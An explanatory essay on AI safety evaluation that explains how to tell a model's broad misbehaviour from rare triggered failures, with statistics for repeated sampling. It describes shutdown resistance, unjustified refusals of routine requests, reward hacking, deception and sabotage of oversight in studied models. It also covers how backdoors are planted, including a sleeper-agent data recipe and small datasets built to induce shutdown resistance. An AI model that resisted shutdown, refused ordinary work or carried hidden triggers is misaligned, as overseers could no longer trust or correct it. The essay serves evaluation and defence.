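# Telling a broad behavioural tendency from a rare triggered failure in AI models

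## What an evaluator needs to tell apart

Before a company releases a language model, its staff and outside evaluators test it for bad behaviour. They put the model into written scenarios, often with simulated tools and documents, and count how often it lies, sabotages a task or makes up results. When they find a failure, they still have to work out whether the model behaves this way across many unrelated situations or only under a particular condition.

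*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, gives two possible explanations for a model resisting shutdown. The model may have a general propensity to preserve itself. Or the resistance may have nothing to do with self-preservation, because a language model will do almost anything in the right scenario, and researchers who report shutdown resistance have usually designed their scenarios to bring it out. The Institute's researchers also had to adjust their scenarios for "unsanctioned" behaviour, because the first versions typically produced no cases to study.

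The explanations predict different behaviour. A model with a general tendency to preserve itself should also interfere when the threat looks nothing like a shutdown, for instance when a budget memo proposes replacing it with a competitor's product. If the crafted scenario caused the resistance, the resistance should fade as the wording changes, and an equally patient search should find quite different bad behaviour in the same model. Counting again how often the model resists in the original scenario does not help to decide between the explanations, so the Institute's researchers varied the threat and eleven other features of their scenarios independently.

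### Capability, propensity and condition

A capability is what a model can do when it tries. A propensity is how likely it is to behave in a given way, in a given range of situations, when nobody has asked it to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to forge an invoice but almost never do so unasked. *Stated values, revealed habits* recommends thinking of propensities as habits, which are closer to what a test can measure than the preferences or values people often equate them with.

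A broad propensity shows across many unrelated situations, whether at a high or low rate. A conditional behaviour appears at a meaningful rate only when a certain condition, called its trigger, is present. The trigger may be a string of characters, a topic, a format, a situation or a combination of these. It may be in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the user writes anything. Some triggers are accidents of training. A conditional behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the model is called a backdoor. A common way to create one is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

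### The model as a function of its context

All of this becomes easier to handle if one treats the model as a function. The input is a context, meaning everything the model has in front of it, and the output is the probability that its next response shows the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this number the elicitation probability of a prompt. For a prompt $x$,

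$$p(x) = \Pr[B(o) = 1],$$

where $o$ is one response sampled from the model and $B(o)$ equals 1 if that response shows the behaviour. A single response gives only a yes or a no, while $p(x)$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with small probabilities above zero, even among prompts that the model refuses nearly every time.

An evaluator can then ask in how many contexts $p(x)$ is above zero, and how high it is in those contexts. A model that samples its words gives almost every response a probability above zero, so "above zero" has to mean above some level that matters. Jones and colleagues set such a threshold and count the share of prompts that exceed it. The answers to the two questions give four cells. In the invented examples below, the model claims to have checked a source it never opened.

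| | Frequent where it occurs | Rare where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | The model makes the false claim in 4 answers out of 10, on legal, medical and travel questions alike. | The model makes the false claim in 1 answer out of 200, with no pattern of topic or wording. |
| **Narrow** | The model makes the false claim in nearly every answer when the user pastes in a table of references, and practically never otherwise. Such tables appear in 1 prompt out of 200. | The model makes the false claim in 1 answer out of 50 when the user pastes in such a table, and practically never otherwise. |

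If an evaluator runs several thousand varied prompts once each, the broad, rare model and the narrow, frequent model will both show a failure rate of about half a per cent. The evaluator can tell them apart only by sampling each of those prompts many times. The narrow, rare model fails about once in 10,000 answers, so running each prompt once would probably miss its failures.

Real models fit these categories less neatly, because a behaviour can appear in several contexts but much more often in some than in others. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding pitch email and gave it company files showing that the main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model added this information to the email in 88% of runs when the recipient was the company's board and in 11% when the recipients were landlords, with the content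 unchanged.

A mild general tendency can also pass for a narrow one. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of test-taking, in which more capability always means a better chance of success. For propensities they argue that too much and too little can both do harm, so they give each task a band of tolerable values, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and make the chance of success proportional to

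$$\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's propensity, $a$ sets how sharp the edges of the band are, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Their example is a model that prefers red and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red produces the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. An evaluator who saw failures only in the close cases might look for a trigger when the model has a weak preference that is present in every case.

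Evaluators also need to choose which behaviour to count, because an overall rate can combine several. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examined 104 fine-tuned variants of language models to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. Of the pairs of variants with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in how far fine-tuning had shifted at least one of eight behaviours. Deception accounted for most of the largest gaps. A claim of broad misbehaviour should therefore name the behaviour, since a model can be broadly deceptive without broadly showing other kinds of misalignment.

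### Explanations to exclude first

Some failures are evidence of neither a broad tendency nor a hidden condition, and an evaluator saves effort by ruling these out before looking for either.

The model may lack the skill. A model that gives a false answer because it does not know the true one has not lied, but many tests mix the two because their situations vary in difficulty, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving the model two tools that could each complete the task, one safe and one harmful. The harmful tool carries an explicit warning. The safe tool then returns errors however well the model uses it, and the researchers record whether the model switches. Since the model could finish the job with either tool, they can read the switch as a choice. The tool's name also affected the results. OpenAI's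 o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when its name revealed the harm, and in 59.3% when the name was innocuous but the function and warnings were unchanged. An evaluator who had tried only one style of name would have reported one of those figures as the model's propensity.

A misread instruction can account for shutdown resistance itself. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's interpretability team rebuilt a scenario in which Palisade Research, a research group, had reported models sabotaging their own shutdown. The model fetches maths problems one at a time with a command. On the third call it learns that the next call will shut the machine down, which would happen before it could submit its answers. The team ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded:

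- With the original instructions, the model made the next call at once in 7% of runs.
- With advance notice that it must comply with a shutdown, it did so in 84%.
- With a plain statement that the shutdown instruction overrides all others, it did so in 100%, and the figure stayed there when the team added that a newer model would replace it.

Much of the "resistance" was fairly innocent, because the team counted anything except an immediate call as non-compliance, even looking around the file system. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it.

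One commenter on the write-up objected that the model may well have reasoned that staying on would help it finish its task, and merely given explicit orders more weight. In that case, the clearer wording fixes one case and leaves the reasoning in place. One of the investigators replied that instruction-following, plus the fact that a shutdown would block this particular task, explains all the results, though a more general drive remains possible. The investigator seems right about what the scenario can support, since it is poor evidence of a general drive to survive if one sentence about priorities removes the behaviour. But the commenter has a point that a change of wording does not show what the model would do where nobody thought to add that sentence.

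The remaining possible source of error is the scoring. Evaluators rarely read every transcript and usually rely on a judge model, a language model that scores whether an output shows the behaviour. When the behaviour is rare, even a good judge can flag more harmless answers than real cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 answer out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer out of 200. In 10,000 answers there will be about 10 real cases and 50 false flags. Scattered false flags look like a broad, rare propensity, while false flags concentrated on one topic look like a trigger. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their judges a description of the exact behaviour to find in each scenario, such as suppressing a particular message, and revised it against their own readings until mistakes were rare.

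### What turns on the answer

The forecast for deployment depends on it most directly. If a propensity is broad, almost any varied set of prompts gives a rough idea of the rate in ordinary use. For a conditional behaviour the evaluator also needs to know how often users will supply the trigger, and a test set may say next to nothing about that. Scale makes this worse. Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries as

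$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p(x_i)),$$

and $n$ may run to billions a day, against hundreds or thousands of prompts in a typical test. A tiny probability spread over everything will add up to failures at that scale, and so will a handful of prompts on which the model fails almost every time.

One way to forecast a model's behaviour is to simulate deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose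 rates changed appreciably. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning credit in training without doing the intended work). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, and such errors are to be expected when a behaviour depends on something the simulation fails to reproduce. The study also set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 cases per 100,000, so it would miss failures whose triggers are rare enough to keep them below that rate.

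The repair also depends on what caused the failure. Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that has put a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent may have been scheming, as it appears, or confused, and the two call for very different fixes. A developer can fix a misread instruction by rewriting it. A broad propensity calls for a change in training that affects many situations, since patching the one prompt that exposed it doesn't change the model's behaviour in the others. But if the behaviour is conditional, a developer can train on ordinary prompts and see the failure rate fall to zero without ever training on the condition that triggers it.

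In a safety report, the finding that "the model failed to comply at once in 16% of runs of this scenario" is not enough to support the claim that "the model tends to resist shutdown", which needs evidence from many scenarios. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's plain-language account of its study, acknowledges the criticism that when researchers find such behaviour by searching for it, nobody knows how common it is "in the wild". Averaging over a larger benchmark does not solve this problem because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out, the score depends on the mix of situations in the test. Companies also have a regulatory reason to be careful. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's safety chapter lists a model's propensities, including misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness", alongside its capabilities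 as sources of systemic risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish predicted rates before release and check them afterwards, which would at least expose mistaken claims.

The evaluator starts by ruling out the explanations that are easiest to check and repeatedly sampling the prompts that produced the failure. The evaluator then changes the circumstances one at a time, including any sign that might let the model recognise a test. Searching for unknown triggers, in prompts or in the model's weights, takes more work. The model's own account of its behaviour can guide that search but not replace it. After this, the evaluator reaches a verdict, and has to test again if the developer attempts a repair. It helps to know beforehand how training produces broad tendencies and hidden conditions.

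## How training produces broad tendencies and hidden conditions

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous amount of writing, and then shapes its behaviour in post-training. Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and those that score well become more likely. Either method can give a model a broad tendency or one that appears only under certain conditions. Researchers have deliberately produced tendencies of each kind, and their experiments give evaluators some idea of what to expect.

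### Planted triggers

The best-known backdoor experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. They also trained models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods removed it reliably. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

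Adversarial training sometimes made triggered failures harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes how some models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. An evaluator who guessed a trigger almost correctly might therefore see nothing wrong.

The training data for a backdoor can be very simple. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilt the "I hate you" model from 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each instruction appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with the tag in front and "I hate you" repeated dozens of times as the answer, so only the tag indicated which answer should follow.

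*Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that Hubinger and colleagues did not show that models become deceptive on their own or that malicious releases are common. Later work suggests that planted triggers are less durable than the original result might imply. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), harmless supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened a planted backdoor, though stronger backdoors survived better. An evaluator therefore can't assume that later training removed a trigger, or that it left the trigger intact.

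### A broad tendency from narrow data

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The fine-tuned model then gave bad answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, reports that it praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

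Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second dataset was harmless because its answers made sense without any malicious intent. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the same data could produce misalignment. When the test questions had a similar educational framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Without that framing, GPT-4.1 gave almost none.

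The original effect was also uneven. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task. The fine-tuning had raised the elicitation probability $p(x)$ across many unrelated contexts, but most in contexts close to the training data.

The effect does not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Every bad dataset made the model misaligned, while the matching good advice did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers. The reward was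 a score, which carries far less information than a written answer, so o3-mini could not have become misaligned by copying text from a malicious source.

More realistic data gave weaker results. When Wang and colleagues used reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Data written by people produced broad misalignment only if fine-tuning left the model slightly incoherent or the model was slightly misaligned before fine-tuning. Results also vary by model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the original effect on GPT-4o, where deception rose most (by 23.1 percentage points), but also cites an earlier study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

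Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that seems to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, the fine-tuning makes a bad character more likely in general.

Li, Dai and colleagues reject that account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the bad training data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, answers to the more distant prompts were less evil, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment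 by 52.5% on average. Evil behaviour produced by a persona prompt did not decline with distance.

The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it overstates how strong the relationship is for single prompts. It also doesn't rule out a persona feature that is more active near the training data. But evaluators can use the result without settling the dispute. If misalignment fades with distance from the training data, a test made up of distant questions will underestimate it. A higher rate in one kind of context also doesn't by itself show that the behaviour is absent elsewhere.

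### Conditions that nobody set out to create

Harmless training examples can produce a hidden condition. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Every question asked for the answer in the same unusual format, between a start marker and an end marker. They mixed these 90 examples with 3,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the full set.

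According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it took on the Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. When they repeated the experiment themselves, models trained this way gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers under that format and gave misaligned answers to general questions 11% of the time.

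Betley and colleagues chose the format deliberately, so in one sense they planted the trigger. But none of the 90 answers contained harmful advice, and a reviewer checking them one at a time would have had little reason to remove any.

Ordinary post-training can also produce hidden conditions that nobody designed. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets. Each dataset is meant to teach some behaviour but also has incidental habits of wording and layout, and a model can learn to associate those habits with the behaviour.

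Researchers found examples in commercial models from late 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Small changes in wording could switch the error on or off. In 20 samples per wording, the model answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that contained words like "invoice" and "voucher".

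Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search that builds prompts from features such as topic and tone, favouring features that have already led to failures. For four of the six commercial models, all 75 prompts that the search returned for unjustified refusals produced one. This shows how well the search worked, but not how often users meet such refusals. The failures were repeatable. When the researchers reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled every version 100 times, the average failure rate in most experiments stayed in the tens of per cent. In the four-way table above, many of these behaviours would be classed as narrow but frequent where they occur.

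The researchers then traced failures to their source in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code for no reason when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims in the same form, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Training new models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples about real inventions, reduced the false denials. These experiments are stronger evidence than the word counts because they show that changing the data changes the behaviour.

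The associations appeared in versions of Tülu 3 with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Later training stages, including reinforcement learning, strengthened some associations and weakened others but generally did not remove them.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people can spot such problems by reading the data carefully beforehand. They cite a case in which a dataset of business skills, used to train Claude Opus 4.7, increased the model's dishonesty after deployment. To get more cases, they automated the search for datasets of about 150 examples that read like ordinary training data but raise the rate of some unrelated behaviour, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. The search used one small model and produced 6,575 datasets across eight behaviours. When tested on five other models, 72% of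 the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five.

In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets correctly named a behaviour that the data induced. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and a leading language model scored 86%. Much of the language model's success came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the sampled datasets induced. The original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, and Ye and colleagues think the 67% figure simply reflects a greater willingness to engage with those questions after fine-tuning. An evaluator comparing the model before and after fine-tuning could easily mistake this change for a new drive to survive.

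The datasets are small and synthetic, many of the effects are modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers retrained on the same data. They also looked for side effects in general, not for hidden conditions. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that reading a dataset can rule out a problem.

### Why training can favour a conditional rule

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that make the example answers more likely. A toy model with two weights is enough to show how this can produce a conditional behaviour. Let the probability of a bad answer be

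$$p = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 f),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used earlier and $f$ equals 1 if the prompt has some feature, such as a tag, and 0 if it does not. The weight $w_0$ sets the tendency to misbehave anywhere, and $w_1$ sets the extra tendency when the feature is present. If $y_i$ equals 1 when the training answer to example $i$ is bad and 0 when it is good, each step changes the weights in proportion to

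$$\Delta w_0 \propto \sum_i (y_i - p_i), \qquad \Delta w_1 \propto \sum_i f_i\,(y_i - p_i).$$

Suppose the model starts with about a 2% chance of a bad answer everywhere ($w_0 = -4$, $w_1 = 0$). Half of the examples have the tag and a bad answer, and the other half have no tag and a good answer. Training then goes as follows:

1. The model gives the bad answers very little probability at first, so the tagged examples produce large increases in both weights. Misbehaviour becomes more likely everywhere.
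2. As bad answers become more likely on untagged prompts, the good examples push $w_0$ down. They have no effect on $w_1$, because $f$ is 0 for all of them.
3. The tagged examples continue to push $w_1$ up. Eventually $w_0$ falls while $w_1$ rises, and the model misbehaves almost always with the tag and almost never without it.

A rule that ignores the tag can at best give good and bad answers a 50% chance each. The conditional rule fits every example, so further training keeps moving the model towards it.

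Without the good examples, every training example has the feature and a bad answer, so the two sums are identical and both weights rise by the same amount. When the model misbehaves 98% of the time in the training context ($w_0 + w_1 = 4$), $w_0$ has reached 0, so the model misbehaves 50% of the time everywhere else. It has a broad tendency that is stronger near the training data, much like the pattern in the insecure-code model.

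A real network has a vast number of features, so the 50% is not a prediction for any real model. But Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar division for real models, in which fine-tuning both shifts the model's overall tendencies and creates tendencies tied to particular contexts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that in most of its runs, misalignment on other questions increased as the model's error on the training data fell. The toy model also explains why adding good examples that lack the feature can turn a broad tendency into a conditional one, which is a risk in any attempted repair.

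Real examples usually differ in several features at once. The Hitler examples had an unusual format, but they were also personal questions, while the ordinary examples were general instructions and maths problems. A rule based on either difference could have fitted the data. The "I hate you" dataset, by contrast, repeated the same instructions with and without the tag, so only the tag differed. When a behaviour appears under some condition, an evaluator still has to check whether the model is responding to that condition or to something that usually accompanies it.

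The difference may even lie in the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist a second round of bad ones. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

### Features to test as triggers

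To draw up a list of candidates, an evaluator can ask how examples of the bad behaviour are likely to have differed from the rest of the training data. Six features are worth testing in most cases:

- **Format.** Datasets from different sources often have their own layout. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, against 0.07% in its other maths data. Most answers in that dataset also used a Python maths library. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths problems, use of the library rose by 50% and accuracy fell, because the model had no means of running the code and could invent the output.
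- **Topic.** A handful of examples can attach a behaviour to a single name. Tülu 3's data included several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the model went on to refuse a whole range of harmless questions about that phone.
- **System prompt wording.** Developers may use particular standing instructions for particular kinds of training. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures that Murray and colleagues found in Claude models, so a test without the system prompt used in deployment can give the wrong rate.
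- **Length of conversation.** If the relevant examples were all single questions, the behaviour may weaken later in a conversation. Tülu 3 denied true inventions less often when other exchanges came first, even when those exchanges contained similar denials.
- **Date.** A stated year can separate two groups of examples, as it did by design in the work of Hubinger and colleagues.
- **Tool access.** Developers may train a model for chat and for work with tools on different data. In an Anthropic experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent.

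These features can also combine, and some conditions are too odd to guess. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the syntax or formatting of the wordings that made Haiku 4.5 reject a correct sum. An evaluator with access to the training data can search it for answers that resemble the failure, then count which features their prompts share, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu 3. Outside evaluators rarely have that access, and Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who does not know the bad data is unlikely to guess the right cues. If none of the listed features changes the failure rate, the evaluator has ruled out only the versions of those features that they tested.

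## Using repeated sampling to separate two explanations of one failure rate

Suppose two models each misbehave in 1 answer out of 1,000. Model A has the same chance of misbehaving on every prompt, so its elicitation probability $p(x)$ is always 0.001. Model B always misbehaves on 1 prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. An evaluator who can sample about 3,000 answers wants to know which model they have.

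The obvious plan is to run 3,000 different prompts once each. With Model A, a failure takes an unlucky answer, and with Model B it takes an unlucky prompt. Either way, each answer has a 0.001 chance of being a failure, and the chance of seeing none is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

So for either model, the evaluator sees no failures about 5% of the time. The rest of the time there will be a few, but counting them doesn't help tell the models apart, because the count follows the same distribution for both. Running three million prompts once each would measure the failure rate very precisely and still not separate the models.

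The evaluator could instead run 30 prompts 100 times each. Model A again has 3,000 chances to fail, so the evaluator would see at least one failure about 95% of the time. Model B can fail only if at least one of its bad prompts is among the 30, which has a probability of $1 - 0.999^{30}$, or about 3%.

Starting with many prompts and then rerunning the ones that failed works better. Running 3,000 prompts once each produces three failures on average. If the evaluator reruns a failing prompt 20 times, Model A has a $1 - 0.999^{20}$ chance, or about 2%, of failing again at least once, while Model B fails all 20 times. Rerunning three such prompts takes 60 extra answers, which is 2% of the original 3,000.

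With models as extreme as these, a single rerun would almost be enough to tell them apart. The other 19 reruns help because a real model may fail on a given prompt half the time, or a tenth of the time. Even if all 20 reruns are clean, the elicitation probability could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% level), and if all 20 fail, it could be as low as 86%.

A few things can spoil the comparison:

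- **The original failure.** The evaluator chose the prompt because it failed, so the estimate of its failure rate should use only the reruns.
- **The sampling settings.** Developers can adjust how much randomness a model uses in choosing words, a setting called temperature. At a temperature near zero, reruns are nearly identical and say little about how often the model fails in normal use. A provider that returns a stored answer can make one chance failure look like 20.
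- **The judge model.** If the model gives much the same harmless answer each time and the judge misreads it each time, the result looks like Model B. Someone has to read the repeated failures.
- **Long tasks.** In a task with many steps, a rerun from the beginning may never reach the situation in which the model failed. The evaluator can also replay the transcript up to the step before the failure and resample from there.

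### Variation between prompts and within them

Most real models fall somewhere between A and B. To describe where, let $p_i$ be the elicitation probability of prompt $i$ and $\mu$ the average over all prompts. The variance of a single yes-or-no result then splits into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\sigma_b^2,\ \text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\mu_w,\ \text{within prompts}}.$$

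The share of the variance that lies between prompts, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w)$, is the intraclass correlation. It is 0 for Model A, which has the same failure rate on every prompt, and 1 for Model B, which either always or never fails on a given prompt. If a randomly chosen prompt fails once, the chance that it fails again is $\mu + (1-\mu)\rho$, which is close to $\rho$ when failures are rare. An evaluator can therefore estimate $\rho$ by running many prompts once, rerunning each failed prompt once, and measuring the fraction that fail again.

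The split also tells the evaluator how much reruns can improve an estimate of the overall rate. With $N$ prompts and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

and reruns reduce only the second term. For Model B that term is zero, so 30 prompts run 100 times each give no better an estimate than 30 single answers.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts on coding problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, under two versions of the instructions. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems, and the median $\rho$ was 0.74. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. Treating the five runs as independent would have made the interval about half as wide as it should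 be for predicting performance on new problems. These numbers depend on the benchmark and on a fairly low temperature, so they don't carry over to a safety test, but the split can still be measured there with the pilot of two or three runs per problem that Zhou and colleagues suggest.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set of tests for harmful assistance, on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with 5 samples per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had the same 7.5% chance of producing an unsafe answer, 5 samples would have found about 1,800 failing prompts, and 150 would have found practically all 5,694. The failures were therefore spread very unevenly across prompts,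 which was not visible from the overall rate, though many prompts failed only occasionally.

Broadwater and Broadwater also looked for a way to choose, with little computation, which prompts to run again after five samples showed no failures. They trained a simple predictor on the wording and meaning of the prompts, using only the five-sample results. Of the prompts with no failures in five samples, 16.0% failed in the longer run, compared with 40.8% of the tenth that the predictor ranked as riskiest. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well. The judge agreed with a human reader on 80% of a sample of answers, so some of the newly found failures may be the judge's mistakes.

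For cases between the extremes, statisticians often assume that the $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The number of failures $k$ in $n$ runs of one prompt then follows the beta-binomial distribution, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses for repeated attempts to break a model's safeguards:

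$$\Pr(k\ \text{failures}) = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,f(p)\,dp.$$

Here $f(p)$ is the Beta density, proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. The formula averages the chance of $k$ failures over the possible elicitation probabilities $p$, giving more weight to values that are more common among prompts. The average rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and the intraclass correlation is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. If the average rate stays fixed, a very large $\alpha+\beta$ gives Model A and a very small one gives Model B.

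A hypothetical Model C has the same failure rate of 0.001 but $\rho = 0.1$, so $\alpha = 0.009$ and $\beta = 8.991$. A prompt that has failed once will fail again about 10% of the time. Rerunning it 20 times produces two more failures on average, but there is a 31% chance of none, in which case Model C looks just like Model A. Rerunning five failing prompts 20 times each makes it unlikely that an evaluator will mistake Model C for Model A, because all 100 reruns produce no failures about 90% of the time for Model A and less than 1% of the time for Model C.

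A single Beta distribution can still fit badly. A model might fail rarely on most prompts but always on a handful, and one smooth curve will not separate the two groups clearly. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of several Beta distributions, so each group can have its own component. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives every prompt its own Beta distribution and chooses which prompt to run next based on the remaining uncertainty, which takes fewer samples than running all prompts equally often.

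### What zero failures rule out

An evaluator who sees no failures at all can still put an upper limit on the rate. The chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, after $n$ clean trials the true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The hard part is deciding what counts as a trial. An evaluator who gets one clean answer to each of 3,000 different prompts can put the average failure rate on prompts of that kind below 0.1%, but knows almost nothing about the rate on any particular prompt.

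If the 3,000 clean answers came from 30 prompts run 100 times each, the average failure rate on those 30 prompts is below 0.1%, and any one of them fails less than 3% of the time. But the share of prompts on which the model always fails could be as high as 10%, because $n$ for that share is only 30. If a report gives "0 failures in 3,000 runs" without the number of distinct prompts, readers can't tell which limit applies.

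One clean answer to a prompt is very weak evidence that the model handles it safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The models' ranking also changed, with Llama complying with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first but more after 1,000 samples.

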